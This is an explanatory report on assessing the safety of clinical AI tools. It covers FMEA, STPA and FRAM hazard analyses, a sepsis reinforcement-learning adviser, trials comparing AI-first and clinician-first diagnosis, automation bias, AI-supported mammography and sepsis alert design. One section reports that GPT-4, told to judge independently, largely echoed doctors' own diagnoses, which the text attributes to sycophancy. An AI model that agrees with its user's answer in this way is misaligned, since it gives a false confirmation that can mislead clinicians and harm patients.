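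Multiplying the three ratings in an FMEA can rank a severe failure below a milder one. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st out of 36 failures, while a positioning error of less than five millimetres scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend keeping the three ratings separate and ranking by severity first, which seems sensible.

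The ratings are also unreliable. Before the cancer centre's team met to agree on scores, its members differed by more than five points on at least one rating for half of the 34 failures then on the list. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 such analyses in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* and concluded that scores should not be compared between sites. A hospital can therefore borrow a vendor's list of failures, but should not rely on the vendor's scores.

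FMEA also takes time. The cancer centre's analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, and another radiotherapy team's took 258. The remedies may take more time than the analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that most recommended remedies would increase the department's workload. More than half the studies proposed extra checks, and very few proposed redesigning the process. A hospital that buys an AI tool to save time may save none if it then adds a check to every recommendation.

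### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction, starting with the outcomes the team wants to prevent, such as harm from a wrong dose. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed it in the late 2000s to address accidents that can happen even when no part breaks. The team then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. In the sepsis unit, the adviser influences the doctor, who instructs the nurse, who sets the pump. Blood pressure readings and examinations of the patient provide the feedback.

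This requires people who know the method and people who know the work. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, for example, four physicists experienced in hazard analysis drew up the diagram, working with a hospital's own physicists and radiation therapists.

The team next takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Take the adviser's recommendation to give fluid or a vasopressor. STPA has four types of unsafe control action:

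1. **Not providing it.** The adviser makes no recommendation for a patient who urgently needs fluid, and the doctor takes the silence as reassurance.
2. **Providing it.** The adviser recommends fluid for a patient who already has too much.
3. **Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The recommendation arrives after a doctor has already given the fluid, and a colleague gives it again.
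4. **Stopping it too soon or applying it for too long.** The adviser keeps recommending a vasopressor after the patient's blood pressure has recovered.

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. For the repeated dose, suppose the nurse gives a bag of fluid at 2:00 and records it at 2:20. At 2:10 the adviser still has no record of the fluid and recommends another bag. A second doctor sees the recommendation and assumes that it already accounts for the first bag. The software has calculated correctly from its data, and late charting is normal on a busy night, so an FMEA that looks for a failure at each step could easily miss this hazard. One remedy would be to display the last fluid dose in the adviser's data, with its time, beside every recommendation.

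STPA can produce many findings, and it does not rank them. One radiosurgery team in Hindmarsh's review used both FMEA and STPA on the same treatment. The FMEA listed 132 failures, while the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 ways they might arise.

Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to AI that helps clinicians diagnose disease from images. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios, including clinicians who fail to check the AI's output and clinicians who dismiss it altogether. The main strength of the analysis is that it includes both automation bias and under-reliance as hazards. But one of the resulting safety constraints, that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, only states a goal, and someone still has to design a way to achieve it.

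Hagiwara and colleagues designed a screen that shows whether different methods of explaining the AI's output agree. On 40 images of skin lesions, they treated an agreement of 0.4 or less as low. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average agreement of 0.13, with little variation, so almost every image would carry a warning on that measure. Clinicians would probably learn to ignore the warnings. Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet tested the screen with users.

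### The functional resonance analysis method

Analysts use FMEA and STPA to look for something unsafe. They use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to study ordinary work and how it varies. FRAM comes from resilience engineering, the study of how systems anticipate, absorb and recover from disturbances, including those that no procedure covers.

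The team interviews and observes staff, then records six things about each activity: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. The output of one activity may be the input or resource of another, so the team can trace how variation in one affects the others. On a quiet day, a nurse records blood pressure within a minute and the laboratory returns results within an hour. On a busy night, both may be late and the doctor may be covering two wards. Staff routinely cope with any one of these problems, but if they coincide, the AI adviser recommends a dose based on the patient's condition three hours earlier, and nobody is free to notice.

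The resulting map also shows where staff prevent trouble unasked. For example, an experienced nurse might phone the laboratory whenever a result is late. If the hospital assumes that the software has made such calls unnecessary, it may remove a safeguard it didn't know it had. FRAM doesn't estimate probabilities or rank priorities, though, and a map of a whole unit can become too tangled to use. It is best for a few activities where the hospital already suspects that the real work differs from the written procedure.

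### The AI Clinician

The imaginary adviser resembles a real research system, the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states, and suggests a dose of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to rewards. The reward here depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

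Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the system's safety. They followed a method called AMLAS, which links hazards in the clinic to requirements that the software must meet. From expert opinion and earlier research, they defined four hazards and counted how often human clinicians had acted in each hazardous way when the situation arose:

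| Hazard | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated over 10 litres and has high pressure in the central veins | 37% |

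The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous action significantly less often than clinicians for three of the hazards, but for the third hazard in the table, the difference could have been chance. The researchers then added a 30-point penalty for every hazardous decision in the training data and retrained the model. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or about 2.2%. The original model would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 1.9%.

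The improvement was real but small. The penalty made the four hazardous actions less likely without forbidding them, and the retrained model still recommended those actions almost 19,000 times. AMLAS also allows constraints that block an action outright. For a maximum dose in an overloaded patient, a block that a doctor can override might be safer than a penalty.

A more basic problem is that some of the decisions classed as hazardous may not have been mistakes. If clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, either care was alarmingly bad or the definition of a hazard included reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment. Others may have had a condition for which doctors deliberately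 raise blood pressure, such as a particular kind of brain haemorrhage. A model trained to avoid all these decisions may therefore sometimes avoid good ones.

The test also favoured the retrained model, because the researchers penalised four patterns and then counted the same four patterns in the training data. They estimated that its expected reward fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, but the estimate came from old records and depended on how they defined the reward. No clinician used the model at the bedside in this study, and no patient received a dose because of it. Festor and colleagues say their approach is necessary but not sufficient, and the system still needs testing in the clinic.

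### Whether the analyses predict what goes wrong

Goodrum and Varkey (2017), in *Prevention is better*, argue that FMEA has a proven record in engineering and that healthcare relies too much on studying accidents after they happen. Waiting for accidents is a poor plan, but there seems to be no study that listed the hazards of a clinical AI tool in advance and then compared the list with what went wrong in use. The closest evidence comes from medicine without AI, and it is mixed.

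Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the kinds of incident the teams listed with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had listed the kind of incident involved in 13 of the 22 reports. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database. Because these incidents had already happened in the same hospitals, the teams had a better chance of identifying them than of predicting future ones.

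At the British cancer centre, the FMEA had covered 25 of 38 reported incidents. The 13 it missed were fairly minor, and most were delays or scheduling problems. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite another radiotherapy analysis that missed 13 of 33 incidents. In each of the three comparisons, the analysis covered roughly 60% to 65% of incidents. These figures are only a rough guide because staff do not report everything, and no doctor reported any of the 38 incidents at the cancer centre.

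Both British studies found that teams think of wrong actions more readily than omissions. This is worrying for AI because staff have nothing to check when a tool produces no output. An FMEA team can partly close this gap by borrowing STPA's first type of unsafe control action and asking of every step, "What if this doesn't happen?"

Hospitals could also collect the missing evidence themselves. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer trained in FMEA sorts incoming incident reports, linking some to failures already on the list and identifying new failures from others. If a hospital made this part of its monitoring from the day it introduced an AI tool, it would soon know how many failures its analysis had missed.

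### A small trial with real patients

Some hazards will appear only when clinicians use the tool to treat patients. A cautious hospital first runs the software on live data without showing its recommendations to anyone at the bedside. Then a few trained clinicians use it on a small number of patients, with a supervisor and a plan for switching it off. This small trial shows how often they use the tool, when and why they disagree with it, what errors occur, and how their use changes with practice.

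A small trial of a tool cannot rule out rare harms. If 100 patients go through it without a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 3%. The clinicians taking part are also often enthusiasts, and they know they are being watched.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from such early trials. An international group of experts agreed on 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how the tool fitted into the work, any changes to the software during the trial, errors and risks to patients, how far users agreed with the AI, and how easy they found it to use. The group, led by Baptiste Vasey of Oxford, argued that going straight to large trials "would expose a considerable number of patients to an unknown risk of harm", as HealthExec reported. Because DECIDE-AI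 covers reporting, a trial can follow every item and still show that the tool is dangerous. The hospital must decide what result would make it stop.

It must also decide what to measure. Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust an AI tool, or count how often they accept its advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task are poor measures of whether the tool is useful. They give four reasons:

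1. Clinicians do not simply accept or reject advice. A doctor might take the sepsis adviser's vasopressor dose but give less fluid than it recommends.
2. The test may give the AI an unrealistic role. Participants in a study may consider advice that would be useless on the ward because it appears after the doctor has written the order.
3. The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient.
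4. The tool may be useful in ways its designers did not expect, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a colleague or patient.

This position paper presents no new data, but its argument is sound when applied to usefulness. For safety, it still matters a great deal whether the doctor follows a recommendation for a dangerous dose, and Sivaraman and colleagues would not abandon reliance measures entirely. An 80% acceptance rate for the sepsis adviser would be excellent if the rejected recommendations were its mistakes, but alarming if they were its best advice. To find out which, the hospital could record the dose each patient actually received, the doctor's reason for it and what the doctor did next, and have specialists who were not involved judge whether the recommendation was right.

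## Whether the clinician or the AI judges first

The doctor using the sepsis adviser sees a recommended dose and then accepts or changes it. A hospital could instead have the doctor write down a dose before the software shows its own. Both arrangements produce two judgments about the same patient. How much safer that is than relying on one depends on how often the doctor and the software make the same mistake.

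In an independent cross-check, two parties judge a case from the evidence, and neither sees the other's answer until both have recorded their own. For example, two nurses might each work out a morphine dose from the prescription and then compare figures. If one nurse only looks at the other's figure and agrees that it seems right, the check isn't independent, because a mistake in that figure may now look reasonable to both of them.

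### How much a second judgement adds

Suppose a clinician misses 10% of the patients who have some disease, and an AI tool misses 15%. If the misses have nothing to do with each other, both will miss 15% of 10%, or 1.5% of patients. If they tend to miss the same patients, the figure is higher. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of zero means that knowing whether the clinician missed a patient doesn't help predict whether the AI did. The first term is the rate at which both would miss a patient if their errors were independent, and the second adds the extra joint misses that occur because they tend to miss the same patients.

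| Correlation between misses | Patients both miss, per 1,000 with the disease |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 69 |
| 0.79 | 100 |

The correlation can't go above about 0.79 in this example, because at that point the AI misses every patient the clinician misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the AI catches 31 of the 100 patients the clinician would have missed, compared with 85 if the errors were independent.

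The formula assumes that somebody acts whenever either party detects the disease, which is a big assumption when the clinician has the final say. Suppose the errors are independent, but the clinician dismisses half of the AI's correct warnings about patients the clinician had missed. The share of patients who go undiagnosed rises from 1.5% to about 5.8%, roughly the same as if the clinician dismissed no correct warnings but the errors had a correlation of 0.4.

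Acting on every detection also increases false positives. If the clinician and the AI each wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, and these errors are independent too, nearly 10% of healthy people will need further tests.

### Four arrangements

A clinician and an AI can make the same error even when neither copies the other. Some cases are hard for anyone. Both may rely on the same incomplete record, such as one that leaves out fluid given in the emergency department. A model trained on clinicians' past diagnoses may also have learned their mistakes. Changing who judges first can only prevent copying, so it doesn't address these other causes.

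The main risk of copying is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Hospitals have four main ways to arrange the work:

| Arrangement | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer and then judges | The clinician anchors on a wrong answer |
| Clinician first | The clinician records an answer, sees the AI's, and may revise | It takes longer, and the clinician may defend the original answer |
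| AI as second reader | The two judge separately, and other people settle disagreements | It needs extra staff to deal with more flags |
| AI on request, or when the clinician is unsure | The AI's answer stays hidden unless the clinician needs help | A clinician who is confident and wrong never sees it |

Breast screening comes closest to using AI as a true second reader. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists already read each mammogram independently, with a consensus conference or an arbitrator where needed, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI as a third reader. The radiologists could not see its results, which kept the judgements separate. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even if neither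 radiologist had flagged it, so no single reader could dismiss the AI's warning. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading.

Few wards can hold a conference over every disagreement, so the practical choice is often whether the AI or the clinician judges first. Clinicians and patients both seem to like having the clinician go first. One trainee in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German general practice trainees, said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." In the experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, patients were more reassured when the doctor formed a view before consulting the AI. The order may also affect how jurors judge a doctor after something goes wrong. None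 of this shows that clinicians make better decisions when they go first.

### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the two orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, nearly all internal medicine specialists. Each doctor spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's, and comment on both.

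The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the case to the AI at the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

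The AI-first doctors averaged 85% and the clinician-first doctors 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from an eight-point advantage for AI first to a two-point advantage for clinician first, so they don't prove that the order makes no difference.

The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers, because no group worked without AI throughout. These doctors looked at each case twice, so some of their improvement may have come from the second look. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's ten-point advantage over the same baseline, although that comparison involves different doctors.

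On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored about nine percentage points higher than the clinician-first group. This gives some reason to doubt that the clinician-first order protects good judgement. But the result was one of several secondary measures in the trial, so another trial should confirm it before a hospital relies on it.

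The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the preprint's figures one uses. That was the highest score, though not significantly higher than either group's, so the doctors added nothing measurable to the AI's performance on these cases. But the cases already included the history, examination and test results, and collecting those is a large part of a doctor's job.

In the clinician-first group, scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's response, but fell in 12.

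### How the doctor's answer influenced the AI's

The clinician-first order should give two independent opinions, since the doctor commits before seeing the AI's answer. But in this trial the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. While reading the transcripts, the researchers began to suspect that it was not doing so.

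The researchers compared the AI's diagnoses with the clinician-first doctors' initial ones in 29 cases from each group, matched so that both sets covered the same patients. When the AI had been given the doctor's answer, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had been given only the case, this happened in 3%. The proposed next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had the doctor's answer and 24% when it didn't. The researchers devised this check after the trial and used a small sample, but the gap in diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance.

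The AI listed five diagnoses, so if three were the doctor's own, only two could be new. The doctor might also take the overlap as confirmation. Language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Everett and colleagues link this tendency to training that rewards answers people like. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a doctor's mistake shapes the model's answer, which is stated confidently and so seems to prove the doctor right.

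A fairly simple engineering remedy is for the software to send the model only the case, save the model's answer, and then compare it with the doctor's. Withholding the doctor's view is a much stronger safeguard than a written instruction to ignore it. The dental radiology paper also suggests recording both judgements before sharing either, but offers this as an idea to test.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

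In the American trial the AI was usually right, so we can learn little from the results about what happens when it is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong recommendations in Pakistan in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given its unmodified recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

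The doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the three sound cases were unaffected, the average loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Making the advice optional did not prevent this loss. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, which makes the size of the harm hard to judge. Suppose doctors score 85% on a case with correct advice, 57% with wrong advice, and would have scored 75% with none. The wrong advice has then lowered their score by 18 points, and the other 10 points of the 28-point gap are the improvement that correct advice would have given them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how much wrong advice lowers scores compared with no advice, but Qazi and colleagues can only estimate the gap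 between correct and wrong advice.

They described what happened as automation bias, but Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that the term is inaccurate. There are good reasons to doubt it, since a low score does not show whether a doctor overlooked evidence that the AI was wrong, as the term implies, or lacked the knowledge to recognise it. It can also be reasonable to trust an adviser that has usually been right, even though this means following it when it is wrong.

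Wrong advice may also mislead doctors when they believe it comes from a person. The dental radiology paper describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors inaccurate diagnostic advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. The advice reduced accuracy in both groups. If the Pakistani doctors would have followed a human consultant's wrong advice just as readily, warnings about AI would not address the problem, but having doctors form their own view first might still help.

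Wrong AI suggestions can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so experience protected them only partly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would knowingly use a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice.

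### When the clinician ignores good advice

Radiologists can also rely too little on an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays and found that diagnosis did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two sources as independent when both came largely from the same image, so they took the AI's agreement as stronger confirmation than it was.

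The AI in this research was accurate enough to justify giving it more weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with disease above those without it, and it estimated probabilities more accurately than 90% of them.

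Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's answer only when the clinician is unsure and the AI is confident, and reported a ten-point reduction in error in that situation. A radiologist would record a reading and a confidence level before the software either showed or withheld the AI's reading. Confident radiologists would not see the AI's reading, which would protect those who are right from bad advice but also withhold good advice from those who are wrong. The method would therefore work well only where radiologists' confidence is a reliable guide to their accuracy.

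The disappointing result in radiology is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. That makes sense, because the person has to know when to overrule the AI, and a person who is worse at the task will often overrule it wrongly.

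Some doctors argue, in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay reported by Medical Economics, that AI should work alone on tasks where it is consistently better than human–AI pairs. The magazine lists studies in which AI did much better than doctors. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of 302. But in another of the studies, the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so it was not a fair test of ordinary practice. Vaccaro's result is also an average across many kinds of task and many ways of presenting advice, so a particular human–AI arrangement may do better. The argument for letting AI work alone is strongest for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, and weak where somebody still has to examine the patient and notice what the record leaves out.

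### Making clinicians commit or reflect first

Cognitive forcing means designing the work so that people must think before they see advice. The software might require a provisional diagnosis, impose a short wait, or ask for one reason the obvious answer could be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with members of the public in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they received the advice immediately with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that busy doctors may not accept them.

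Tests with clinicians are fewer and less encouraging. In *Who goes first?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first may therefore have reduced automation bias but increased under-reliance, perhaps because doctors tend to defend an answer they have written down.

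Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also take more time, though the veterinary radiologists took no longer when they did so. In the trial of GPT-4, the clinician-first doctors spent 57 seconds more per case than the AI-first doctors, a difference that could have been due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds about half an hour. Hospitals could save much of that time by requiring a provisional answer only for decisions that are both difficult and dangerous to get wrong.

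Another option is to warn doctors about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

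This requires less of the doctor than cognitive forcing does, but it depends on the checking models failing on different cases from ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models trained on much of the same text may share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, and then the light will be green when it should be red. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a fairer test.

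Emergencies and urgent alerts may leave no time for a written first opinion, but the designer can still choose what the AI shows. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment on trauma care with 35 clinicians from six health systems. A display could summarise information about the injured patient and leave the judgement to the clinician, or give the same information with a recommended treatment. It was the version with a recommendation that made clinicians more likely to decide correctly than they were with no AI. Clinicians disagreed sharply about whether they wanted recommendations, and waiting for enough data to make an accurate one could mean it came too late to use. The experiment was small and took place on a screen, but it is a reason not to assume that withholding the AI's conclusion is safer.

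### Breast screening with fewer second readings

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening that dropped most second human readings. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

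*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers at screening was encouraging, but it did not show whether the single readers were missing dangerous ones.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. Screening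 caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result, according to epocrates.

The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers. About 1.6 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer with AI and 1.8 without, as calculated from the detection and sensitivity figures. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding extra cancers at screening. Some of these might have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosis would also be expected among small cancers, so a fall in advanced cancers in later years would be stronger evidence of benefit.

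In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's marks and most mammograms had only one human reader, so there was no independent cross-check. The approach worked by concentrating radiologists' attention on the women at highest risk, while a radiologist still read every mammogram. This is a good reason not to require independent cross-checks for every AI tool. But the trial tested one product on one repetitive task, and its result does not carry over to a language model that suggests diagnoses on a ward.

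The arrangement also helps least with cancers that both radiologists and AI find hard to see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the software used in MASAI on earlier mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, but to 45.0% of interval cancers. If radiologists miss 26% of cancers, as they did in MASAI's standard group, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the radiologists' misses and the software's. This is a rough estimate from two countries' data, and it probably overstates their tendency to overlook the same cancers, because some interval cancers could not have been seen at screening.

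A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, but to 44.5% of the interval cancers. It had improved only at finding cancers that radiologists were already catching. By the same calculation, the correlation rose to about 0.55, and the share of cancers that both missed stayed at about 14%. A hospital that judged the update by the software's own accuracy would wrongly conclude that it caught more of the cancers radiologists miss.

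## From an alert to a team's response

Reading a mammogram takes one or two people at a screen, but a deterioration alert helps the patient only after somebody has gone to the bedside, called a doctor and started treatment. Any of these steps can fail even when the alert is correct.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a man on a surgical ward has a rising pulse and falling blood pressure at 2:00 in the morning, and the hospital's software rates him at high risk of sepsis. A good protocol settles in advance what happens next:

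1. One named person receives the alert. If it goes to everybody on the ward, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.
2. That person, usually the man's nurse, examines him and measures his blood pressure again, in case someone mistyped the last reading.
3. The nurse phones the doctor on call, reports the alert and the examination, and asks the doctor to come.
4. The doctor repeats the main facts and says when they will arrive. The nurse confirms that the doctor has them right.
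5. The doctor examines the man and decides whether to treat him for sepsis, though the nurse may disagree.
6. If the doctor has not answered within, say, ten minutes, the nurse calls a second named doctor without having to ask permission.

*Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a protocol in which, after an electronic alert, the nurse has five minutes to make a first assessment and the core team has 15 minutes to reach the bedside. Staff must record when the alert arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when the nurse notified the doctor, so the hospital can see where a delay arose. The alerts come from fixed rules about vital signs and blood tests, so a hospital can run such a protocol without machine learning.

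### Closing the loop

The fourth step is an example of closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats or acknowledges a message and the sender confirms that it was understood. Air traffic control depends on it. When a controller clears a flight to descend to 5,000 feet, the pilot reads the altitude back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Nuclear control rooms use a three-part version, in which a supervisor tells an operator to open a particular valve, the operator repeats the instruction with the valve's label, and the supervisor confirms it before the operator acts.

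Before the Tenerife collision, a communication loop seemed closed when it was not. The KLM first officer read back the route clearance and added that the aircraft was "now at take-off". The controller had not cleared it to take off. He said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but a simultaneous radio call from the other aircraft blocked the second part. The "OK" acknowledged the message without showing how the controller had understood it.

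On the ward, a doctor might hear a blood pressure of 80 as 180, and reading it back to the nurse would expose the mistake. Reading it back would not help if the nurse had measured the pressure wrongly, or if both had settled on the wrong diagnosis.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, alerts emergency nurses, who can answer that they will notify a doctor immediately. This answer stops the alert from appearing again for 12 hours, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). The nurse can message the doctor from the same screen, but a nurse who clicks the answer, gets called to another patient and forgets to notify the doctor leaves a record of a response that never happened. It would be safer to keep the alert open until the doctor has acknowledged the message.

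### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the software raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the software stays silent. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, 2% of whom are developing sepsis, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

- Of the 20 patients with sepsis, 16 trigger an alert.
- Of the 980 without it, 98 trigger an alert.
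- Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true. That is 14%, or one in seven.

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Most alerts are false because 49 patients don't have sepsis for every one who does, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 17%. The tool would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half its alerts to be true at 80% sensitivity.

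The same tool will do better where sepsis is more common. At Duke University Hospital, 6.5% of adults who came to the emergency department over six months in 2018 had sepsis, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* puts the figure at over 20% for adults admitted through that department. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they rarely do exactly, the results would be:

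| Patients | Share with sepsis | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| The ward in the example | 2% | 14% |
| Adults arriving at Duke's emergency department | 6.5% | 36% |
| Adults admitted through it | 20% | 67% |

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after too many alerts. The workload and the number of false alarms explain much of it. If each bedside check takes ten minutes, the 114 alerts take 19 hours of staff time, more than 16 of them spent on false alarms. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right six times out of seven. Telling staff to be more vigilant is a weak remedy because they keep learning from experience that most alerts are false.

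The number of alerts each person receives also matters. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER to a sensitivity of 80%. In earlier tests, that setting had a PPV of only 20.1%, or about four false alarms for every true one. But the two emergency departments received only about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without answering, and their responses stayed consistent over five months.

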